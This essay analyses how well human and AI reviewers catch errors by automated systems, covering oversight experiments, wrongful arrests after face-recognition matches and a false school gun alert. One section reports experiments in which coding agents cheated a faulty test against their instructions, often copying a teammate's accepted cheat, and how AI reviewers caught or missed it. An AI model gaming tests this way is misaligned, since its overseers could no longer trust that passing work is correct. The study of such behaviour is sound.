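Skipping checks when errors are rare can be a sensible choice for the reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) told an AI reviewer that looking up one line of a company's accounts took 3 minutes and that an escaped error would lose 10 hours. Checking every line would take 27 minutes, which is worth it only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600). If a reviewer followed this rule rigidly and its full check never failed, it would check every draft at an error rate of 5 percent, and no errors would escape. If the developer improved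 the system to 4 percent, the reviewer would check nothing, and 40 of every 1,000 drafts would go out with an error.

Real reviewers would probably make spot checks instead of stopping entirely. The reviewer in the experiment, the model Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked more when told that errors were more common, though not in the way the theory predicted. Still, the example shows how a better system can do more harm even if nobody is lazy. The reviewer's incentives have to reflect the harm to everyone. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate. Planting test errors might be a cheaper way to keep people checking.

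### Errors without a warning sign

In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made automated checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic tests that could not expose the problem or misread evidence of it.

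Better displays may not help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy hardly changed. An assessor should therefore give little weight to how confident reviewers say they are.

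Most errors also seem to be silent. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analyzed 100,000 real chatbot conversations and found that in 79 percent of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of those users presumably noticed and left, so 79 percent is closer to an upper bound on *m* than an estimate of it. When the researchers replaced the original answers with ones from newer models, failures became much less common, but most of the remaining ones were still invisible.

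People do better when they can verify an answer by looking at it. The experiments in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* had people search images of the letters T and L while a simulated AI drew boxes around supposed targets. The boxes improved performance on images that contained a target even when only half of the boxes were right. A careful searcher can dismiss a wrong box in a second or two. The effort required also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work.

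An organization can therefore lower *m* by making errors visible or easy to check, which may work better than asking reviewers to be careful. It also helps if the system flags its doubtful outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

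### Rejecting the right recommendations

Reviewers can also fail by overruling the AI in the wrong cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed.

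About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned that relying on the generic version could lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed both versions equally. Those working alone somewhat favored women, but those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

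Participants still often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by following the AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the reluctance to take a machine's advice. This reluctance didn't protect anyone from the biased system, because people overruled it partly to suit their own preferences.

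The experiment gives no miss rate, but it shows the flaw in estimating one from how often a reviewer's log records disagreement with the AI. A reviewer who rejects 45 percent of outputs regardless of quality will catch 45 percent of the errors and also reject 45 percent of the correct outputs. An assessor has to compare the reviewer's rejection rate for wrong outputs with the rate for correct ones.

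*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions that an AI model passed to people because it had low confidence. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong, so a rejection was only weak evidence of an error. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9 percent of the time, so many of them probably did not know the answer. Passing the hardest cases to a human reviewer does little good if they are hard for people too.

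### AI as the second checker

An AI reviewer costs much less than a second person. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even an imperfect one makes people safer, because its errors are largely independent of human lapses of attention. This argument is plausible for an AI that audits people's work but weaker for one that audits another AI, since the two AIs may have learned the same mistakes.

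Miss rates for AI reviewers vary widely. In *Counting the Bandages*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written financial drafts with planted defects. When it could look up only one line of the accounts, it caught about a third of the defects, a miss rate *m* of about two-thirds, even though it chose the defective line about twice as often as a random lookup would have. In an experiment in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an AI reviewer that read the full code approved only 1 of 172 cheating solutions, a miss rate of 0.6 percent. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with the idea that access to the original evidence matters more than the reviewer's skill.

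Vaid's 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, also show that agents can repeat an error even after a reviewer catches it. The agents solved programming problems in which one automated test was faulty. Correct code failed this test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated, but 94 percent did once they could see that a teammate's cheat had passed the test. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat but left it in the shared record, 59 of 172 agents (34 percent) still cheated.

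Catching an error can thus raise the error rate *e* for the work that follows. If all of that work goes through the same reviewer, few cheats should reach a user, but the reviewer has many more to stop. Vaid's results suggest some remedies. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted one warning, and to 2 after a second warning. Replacing an agent with a fresh one, which had only its predecessor's notes, removed most of the carry-over to new problems. Hiding rejected cheats from the other agents would be another obvious step.

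Similar agents were also far from independent in these experiments. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2 percent of the rest. That is close to high dependence on the nuclear engineers' scale, though the match is loose because the scale describes misses by reviewers. The choice of model matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These results all come from programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

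Teams of AI agents can let errors through even when no agent cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the scenario, a missed case was fatal, treatment was expensive, and the agents could not meet both the safety target and the budget. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, which means it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 septic patients in the test data. With two weaker models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points.

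The transcripts suggest that teams scored low through neglect rather than because they prioritized the budget. Psychologists call this kind of neglect diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the whole program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. Those that did notice were less likely to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. The AI model that rated the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its ratings, though it had to quote evidence for them. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviors explained much less of the gap.

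Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewing agents, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one of the eight coders responsible for safety, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This needs no extra agent, but someone must be able to both examine the finished system and act on what they find, which most of the reviewers could not do. The researchers tested only Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

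### From the laboratory to the workplace

AI errors are far more common in these experiments than in most real use. Thirty percent of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong, and so was half of the advice to one group of doctors in Pakistan. People who meet that many errors have good reason to become suspicious, so a reviewer whose system makes one error a month may well miss a larger share. But reviewers at work may also catch more than volunteers do, because volunteers know that no patient will suffer, and a doctor at work can often order another test or ask a colleague. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

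For a single reviewer facing plausible errors, one-half seems a sensible starting value for *m* until the organization's own drills give a better one. Even two fully independent reviewers would then miss a quarter of the errors. This matters especially for AI agents because 74 percent of the 86 deployed systems in a survey cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* rely mainly on human evaluation.

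Experiments also give reviewers guidance and authority that they may lack at work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, lists assumptions about oversight that often fail. Organizations assume that the system will hand unusual cases to a person, and that this person knows what to do, is able to do it, has suitable intentions and has the authority to decide. In the laboratory, researchers choose the cases, explain the task and let participants reject whatever they like. Some of the bank and personnel staff whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said that at work they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

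The EDPS supports its list with real cases of varying strength. Police in Durham, England, used a tool from 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of that bias by itself, because the tool may often have been right.

In 2020, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm, so it could not have stopped wrong grades even if it had spotted them.

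## Police face recognition in the street and in arrest warrants

Dietterich's officer with a face-recognizing body camera was a thought experiment, but police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of such cameras in December 2025, and US immigration agents were already identifying people in the street with a phone app. Detectives also use face recognition at a desk, to search for an unknown suspect among millions of photographs. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knows of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face search, even though detectives may have months to check a result, which ought to make desk use much safer than street use. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida lawsuit, describes a pattern of desk work in which a search is followed by a visual comparison and an arrest.

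### Body cameras in Edmonton

Axon, the American maker of the Taser, supplied the cameras, and up to 50 officers wore them for a month. The police wanted to find out whether the system could eventually alert officers to a person with a "safety flag", a warning from an earlier encounter, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*.

During the trial, officers received no alerts while on duty. The system compared the faces of people within 13 feet (four meters) of a camera with mugshots of flagged people, and officers trained in face recognition were to review possible matches later. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* puts the number of flagged people at 6,341. According to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), CBC News obtained documents that put the number at about 7,000 and show that the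 software came from the Israeli company Corsight AI.

Because the police held back the alerts, a false match could not change how an officer treated anybody. But this also left the hardest question untested, which is how officers would respond to a false match. A warning that someone is dangerous is useful only while the officer is dealing with that person, so a police force that adopts the system will probably want live alerts. Edmonton's police said that more tests could follow in 2026 if they liked the results.

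Live alerts would be riskier here than at a rugby match in Cardiff, where a false alert sent two officers to ask a stranger's name. A false safety flag marks a harmless person as violent, and the officer who sees it may be alone. The officer may reach for a weapon, and the person's alarm may then seem to confirm the flag. A reviewer at headquarters could confirm each match before the officer sees it, which would probably work for a routine traffic stop. But in a confrontation that lasts seconds, the warning would come too late.

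In 2019, Axon's ethics board advised against face recognition on body cameras, calling the technology too flawed and too biased, and the company paused the work. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, now argues that the software has become much more accurate and the rules clearer, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The software probably is much more accurate, but that gives officers no more time to notice the errors that remain. Kate Robertson, who has studied police algorithms for nearly a decade, told CBC that Edmonton's program was likely the riskiest of its kind she had seen in Canada, as Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) reports.

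Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected that the police had started without approval. The police replied that the regulations required them to submit a privacy assessment, which they had done that week, but did not require them to wait for an answer. McLeod said that the law makes no exception for pilots, and warned that the trial might end before her review did. She was still reviewing it in April 2026, more than three months after the trial's planned end. The Edmonton Police Commission, a separate oversight body, said it had no objections. The privacy commissioner was independent enough to serve as an outside check, but in practice she could not stop the trial.

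### Mobile Fortify

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and other parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares the image with government photographs and returns a name and other records. The databases it searches hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2025) wrote in a letter to DHS, which two dozen other organizations signed, that people cannot refuse a scan.

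The size of the database matters a great deal, because every additional photograph is another chance of a false match. Suppose that the software wrongly matches one pair of different faces in 100 million, and that a blurred or badly lit picture makes this ten times worse. Then

expected wrong candidates per search = number of images × chance of a wrong match per pair

| Collection | Images | Wrong candidates, clear picture | Wrong candidates, poor picture |
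| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edmonton's watchlist | about 7,000 | 0.00007 | 0.0007 |
| Florida's police database | 38.5 million | 0.385 | 3.85 |
| The DHS databases | 1.2 billion | 12 | 120 |

The error rates are only illustrations. Operators of large databases can require a closer resemblance before they accept a match, many of the 1.2 billion images must show the same people, and one scan may not search all of them. But the comparison shows why a good record with a short watchlist is little evidence of how accurate a search of a whole country's photographs would be.

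ICE has told lawmakers that the app's determination of a person's immigration status is "definitive" and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. This has some merit because people can forge or borrow documents. However, the app returned two different names, both wrong, for a woman whom agents detained during an immigration raid in Oregon. An official of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, testified about her case.

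The second scan was useful because it gave a different name from the first. If the agents had stopped after one scan, they would have had a wrong name and no sign of a problem. Two matching results would have been weaker evidence, because the system can match someone to the same lookalike twice.

The rules are more cautious elsewhere in the same department. CBP developed the app, but when there is a problem with a match, CBP officers check other sources such as federal identity documents. A 2023 DHS directive forbids using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, and EPIC asked DHS whether it still applies. The privacy officers of ICE and CBP had decided that existing assessments adequately covered the app. EPIC disagreed because the assessment it examined dealt with people already under investigation or subject to removal, while agents can point the app at anyone.

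An agent who has already detained someone can usually wait an hour while a colleague checks the person's papers, so ICE has much more control over the time window than a police officer facing an armed suspect. ICE created its main problem by telling agents to prefer the app to the evidence most likely to expose an error.

### Staffed vans in Britain

South Wales Police, which kept the operator in the van and the officers on the street, has had no false alerts in 80 deployments. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one false alert in about 27 deployments. Even that would be a tiny fraction of the number of false alerts at the 2017 Champions League final.

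The operators' current skill is harder to judge because they have had almost no false alerts to reject. Planting a few false alerts would test it. Less depends on the operators here than in Edmonton's intended use, because officers still talk to the person and ask for identification before making an arrest.

The technology is spreading in both forms. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026) reports that Merseyside Police will use live recognition in Liverpool, and that London's Metropolitan Police has given phone-based recognition to 100 officers in a pilot. Phone-based recognition can be as safe as recognition from a van if the officer has stopped the person calmly and is allowed to trust the person's passport over the phone's result.

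### What a "93% match" means

An investigator at a desk submits a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software returns a list of similar faces, each with a similarity score. The score is not the probability that the two faces belong to the same person, so a match with a score of 93 percent can be more likely wrong than right.

That probability depends on the size of the database, the quality of the picture, and whether the culprit is in the database. Suppose Florida's database has an 80 percent chance of including the culprit, and the search has a 90 percent chance of finding them if it does. Each search then produces 0.72 correct candidates on average. With a clear picture and the error rate assumed above, it also produces 0.385 wrong ones, so about 65 percent of the candidates are right. With a poor picture, it produces 3.85 wrong ones, and only 16 percent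 are right. The candidate at the top of the list is more likely to be the culprit than the others are, but may still be a stranger who looks like the culprit.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in an earlier Detroit case quotes the city's former police chief, James Craig, who guessed that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96 percent of the time. Such a tool might still be worth having, but it becomes dangerous when nobody checks the names it produces. If checking a name takes two hours, detectives would spend about 50 hours for each correct identification, which is reasonable in a murder case.

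### An arrest in Jacksonville Beach

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl under twelve out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, for the crime. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to a truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU's complaint describes the investigation in unusual detail, but it is one side's account, and some of its allegations rest on belief rather than documents.

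An officer photographed a computer screen showing the security footage. Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, sent the pictures to nearby agencies, and James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a face search. On December 15, 2023, Walters reported a "93% match" to Dillon. The judge signed the arrest warrant 230 days later. According to the complaint, at least six people or groups had a chance to catch the error in that time.

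| Who | What could have stopped the arrest | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walters, who ran the search | The poor picture and the other candidates on the list | Walters sent one name and no warning about reliability |
| O'Connell, the investigator | Dillon's denial, home address and facial scar, and a search for Dillon's cars | O'Connell phoned Dillon, said "I'm convinced it's you", and later left the contrary evidence out of the warrant application |
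| The police employee who answered when Dillon called back | A suspect's offer to cooperate | The employee said that O'Connell's call sounded like a scam |
| The restaurant manager | Memory of a customer seen several times | The manager picked Dillon from six photographs, "100%" sure |
| O'Connell's supervisors | The whole file, which lay untouched for six months | Nobody reviewed the match or the lineup |
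| The prosecutor's office and the judge | The power to refuse a warrant | They received an application without the evidence in Dillon's favor |

The manager had told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon lived five hours' drive away, so that alone should have ended the case against him. License-plate readers had also recorded neither of his cars in the county around the day of the crime. A judge would have wanted to know this, although it does not prove innocence, since he could have traveled in someone else's car.

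If six independent reviewers each missed half of the errors, only one error in 64 would get past all of them. The people in this case were far from independent, since the prosecutor and the judge relied on what O'Connell chose to put in the application, and the supervisors apparently did not look. Adding more reviewers like these barely lowers the chance of missing an error that the investigator has already accepted.

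The lineup is the most misleading of the checks because it looks like new, human evidence. The software selected Dillon because Dillon looked like the man in the footage. The police then put Dillon's photograph alongside five photographs of people who resembled Dillon, so the others probably looked less like the culprit than Dillon did. A witness who honestly picks the closest face will tend to repeat the software's mistake. In more than half of the 15 known cases, a witness picked the wrong person in this way. All 15 cases ended in a wrongful arrest, so they do not show how often witnesses prevent one by rejecting a lookalike.

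The police deny that face recognition was the only reason for the arrest. They say two witnesses identified Dillon from a set of similar photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The complaint describes only one lineup, shown to a manager who had been too busy to follow what the man said to the girl. A second witness's identification would add less evidence than it seems if both witnesses chose from the same photographs.

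The agencies that supplied the technology blame the investigator. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the state's shared database, told WUSF that results "are never matches" and that officers must establish their case by independent means (*How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest*, 2026). Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of any detective who brought in only a face match, "I would probably kick you out of my office", according to Action News Jax. Both statements describe the right procedure, but Waters's own sergeant called the result a 93 percent match.

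Waters's office also arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a stolen car. A deputy had matched Richardson, with a score of 85 percent, to surveillance video and a fake identity card, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. This case also involved a photo lineup, according to the ACLU's complaint. Atlanta Black Star's *‘I Lost Everything’* reports that Richardson had been at work 400 miles away, and spent a month in jail in Charlotte and 50 more days in jail in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after Richardson had lost a job, a home and custody of two children.

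### Six months in jail over a Fargo case

The longest detention among these cases began with a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo police used face recognition to link Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, to the suspect. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She was in jail until December.

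The Fargo detective and whoever supervised the case were the first people who could have prevented this. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota and that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime. Those transactions were on record before the arrest. A detective investigating a bank fraud presumably knows how to obtain bank records, and a few days' delay would have harmed the investigation little.

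The marshals were unlikely to catch the error, because officers who carry out an arrest for another state normally rely on the warrant and do not reinvestigate the crime. The jails had even less reason to examine the evidence, although they held someone who was making a claim that anyone could check. After the arrest, each day without a check also did irreversible harm. When a face match leads to an arrest far from the crime, a judge should therefore look at the case again if the police have not placed the suspect near the scene within, say, two days.

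Fargo's police department at first denied any wrongdoing. In March 2026 its then-chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that the investigation contained errors and apologized to the community, but not to Lipps. Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September. The city has since asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

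### "Investigative lead only"

Police departments usually have a rule against this mistake. Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, face recognition results are "strictly investigative leads", and officers must make their own identification. But the policy does not specify what evidence to collect, how to judge the quality of a picture, what to disclose to a judge, or which supervisor must approve the warrant application, so an officer can sincerely believe that a glance at two photographs satisfies it.

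The police in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar rule, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. In 2024 police arrested Osorio for check fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed the suit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer, to proceed.

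Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and saw good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage, Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

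The ruling matters because it gives detectives a personal reason to check. An unenforced policy may do little when an investigator is already convinced. The prospect of a lawsuit might do more, and so might a judge who asks about software before signing a warrant. But the ruling covers only arrests with no corroboration, and detectives could still argue that something counts as corroboration, most obviously a lineup like Dillon's.

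Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face match and a lineup, and held him for about 30 hours. The city settled the resulting lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000. Detroit now forbids arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup, and Indiana has the same rule. In a brief in Porcha Woodruff's case, also in Detroit, the ACLU (2024) argued that a lineup that follows a face match is "inherently suggestive". Based on the evidence in the complaint, Detroit's rule would have blocked Dillon's arrest.

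There is little evidence yet on whether the rule works. The July 2026 complaint in Dillon's case lists three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the settlement. Three arrests in five years is a rate of 0.6 a year, so even if nothing had changed, there would be a 30 percent chance of none in the next two years. Cases can also take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, arrested in June 2021, but the case became public only in April 2026. Because of such delays, the national count of 15 is almost certainly too low.

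### What the police would lose

The police argue that face recognition identifies suspects they would otherwise never find. In its guidance, the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) argues in general terms that the tool helps investigations and public safety, but repeats that a match alone cannot justify an arrest or a search. Witnesses and informants also name innocent people. Nobody can work out from a list of 15 arrests how often the tool misleads detectives, because the list omits searches that helped and those that detectives checked and dropped. At least 196 agencies had access to Florida's database in 2022, so the number of searches is probably large.

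In a Cleveland murder case, a face search pointed the police to a man named Tolbert, and they found evidence when they searched his home. But they had not told the judge who approved the search that they were relying on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns*. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed. If the evidence is as good as the prosecutors think, the software found the right man, and the police put the case at risk by concealing its use.

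Better disclosure would therefore protect good cases as well as innocent people. It would take detectives some time, and some true matches would not lead to an arrest because the police could find no other evidence. That is a real loss, but the police shouldn't arrest a suspect while only a similar face connects them to the crime.

### Verdicts on the street and the desk

The table applies the four conditions to each use as its operators intend it or carry it out. The irreversibility scores range from 0 (nothing to repair) to 5 (death).

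| Condition | Live alerts on body cameras | Mobile Fortify, with results treated as definitive | Staffed vans | Desk search before an arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | Present | Present in a raid, but mostly avoidable after a detention | Absent | Absent |
| Lone operator | Present when an officer patrols alone | Present if one agent acts on the result | Absent | Absent on paper, but one investigator controlled the evidence |
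| Irreversibility | 5, if an officer shoots | 3, for a wrongful detention or removal | 1, for a short stop | 3, for days or months in jail |
| No independent second check | Present | Present, because the result outranks documents | Absent | Present |
| Verdict | Rule out | Change the setting first | Allow | Change the setting first |

Live alerts fail because the officer has no time to question a warning and often no colleague who could. Police could still use a different system, in which a reviewer confirms each match before the officer faces the person. Edmonton's trial was acceptable under these four conditions because no alert reached an officer on duty, but the police should have waited for the commissioner to answer the separate question of whether it was lawful.

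ICE could fix the worst fault in Mobile Fortify by adopting the practice of CBP, the agency that built it. Agents would treat a result as a reason to ask more questions, accept documents as evidence against it, and detain someone further only if a second person, who must also examine the documents, agreed. The EU requires two people to verify certain biometric matches, but this would add little if both looked only at the same pair of faces, because even professional examiners make errors in about 30 percent of simulated tasks, according to the ACLU's complaint. By the nuclear engineers' formula, if two highly dependent reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors, both would miss the same error about 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for two independent reviewers.

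For desk searches, the most valuable change is to require investigators to look for evidence that the suspect was somewhere else. Such evidence existed in all four cases: Lipps's bank records, Richardson's job, Osorio's proof of being away from the bank, and the lack of any trace of Dillon's cars. A second investigator should examine the evidence without seeing the similarity score, and should have the power to block the warrant application. The application should describe to the judge the software, the quality of the picture and everything that points away from the suspect. Until a department can show from its files that investigators do this, it should not seek arrest warrants that depend on a face match.

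## The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

In the arrest-warrant cases, nobody with the power to stop the arrest examined the evidence properly. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, three trained reviewers recognized an AI system's mistake within two minutes and canceled its alert. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of Doritos.

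The system, Omnilert Gun Detect, searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that staff at the vendor, Omnilert, review each image that scores above a threshold and decide whether to forward it to the school district. The district's safety office then either validates the alert and calls the police or cancels it. If the office cancels the alert, nobody is supposed to act on it. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025).

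### From the alert to the handcuffs

The district's update gives the times, and The Banner gives the number of people who received the alert.

| October 20, 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police department |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the police department review the images and cancel the alert |
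| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (the police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen and three friends were waiting for a ride home after football practice. According to their lawsuit, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The officers ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. One officer allegedly thanked the students for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem".

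These are one side's allegations, but body-camera footage supports the main points. It shows officers ordering several people to the ground and handcuffing Allen, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The officers then looked at the image that triggered the alert, and several of them thought it looked more like a bag than a weapon. By then they knew there was no gun, which made it easier to see a bag. Still, the reviewers had reached the same conclusion from the images alone, so this error was not especially hard to spot.

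### How good the alerts were

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to a bag of chips. The hand was near the hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. A company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag.

The inspector general counted about 9,500 cameras on the system (the district says more than 7,000) and thousands of alerts since 2023. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of what the software flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police, which is fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's flags.

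The students' lawsuit cites the second figure as proof that more than 99 percent of alerts were false. Matthews points out that some alerts showed replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look, so the share of false alerts is lower, though probably still very high. As with the faces in Cardiff, software that rarely makes a mistake can still produce mostly false alerts. If the district received 5,000 alerts in two years, each camera produced one about every four years on average. Each of the 165 schools would have received an average of about 15 alerts a year, nearly all of them harmless.

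According to the lawsuit, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90 percent probability of showing a gun. Like the "93% match" to Robert Dillon, this was probably not a real probability. If it had been, and if the score was typical of the alerts the district received, nine in ten of those alerts should have shown a gun.

A reviewer who canceled every alert without looking would be right more than 99 percent of the time, so the district would have to plant images of real guns to find out how often its reviewers miss one.

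### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as a separate text. The inspector general wrote that using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text ...".

The principal tried to contact the safety staff, apparently without success. According to the inspector general's account, the principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The account does not support the idea that the principal saw the cancellation and ignored it.

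The information also got worse as people passed it on. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says on its lawsuit page, *Omnilert*, that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot from the original alert, which would not have shown a later cancellation. By the time the first officer arrived, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds as if somebody had seen one. According to the lawsuit, one officer said "It's the Omnilert" at the scene, but only after the searches had found nothing.

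The police department had the correct information the whole time, because one of its staff had helped cancel the alert. Ten people in the department had received the original notification. But nobody had passed the cancellation on to the precinct that sent the cars, and the officers who went to the school had not seen it.

More recipients made this failure more likely. An extra reviewer can only stop an action, but each extra recipient at Kenwood could start one. If *k* people besides the reviewers receive an alert, and each has a small chance *q* of missing the cancellation and calling the police, then

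chance that a canceled alert brings the police = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, or roughly *kq*

The 15 recipients presumably included the three reviewers, which leaves 12 other people. If *q* were one in 10,000, about one canceled alert in 830 would bring the police. The true rate is probably lower, since Kenwood appears to be the only reported case among thousands of alerts. But whatever *q* is, sending alerts to 12 extra people carries about 12 times the risk of sending them to one extra person.

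### Whether the system worked as intended

The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program is based on human verification and "did what it was supposed to do". Omnilert has also maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for people to review. The police said their officers responded appropriately to the information they had.

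Each of these statements is defensible for one part of the process. The software is supposed to flag doubtful cases, the reviewers corrected this one quickly, and officers who hear that someone has a weapon will arrive prepared for one. But the district also chose who would receive the alerts and how they would learn of a cancellation, and those choices are as much a part of the system as the cameras. The police came even though the reviewers had noticed the error, so the reviewers did not catch it.

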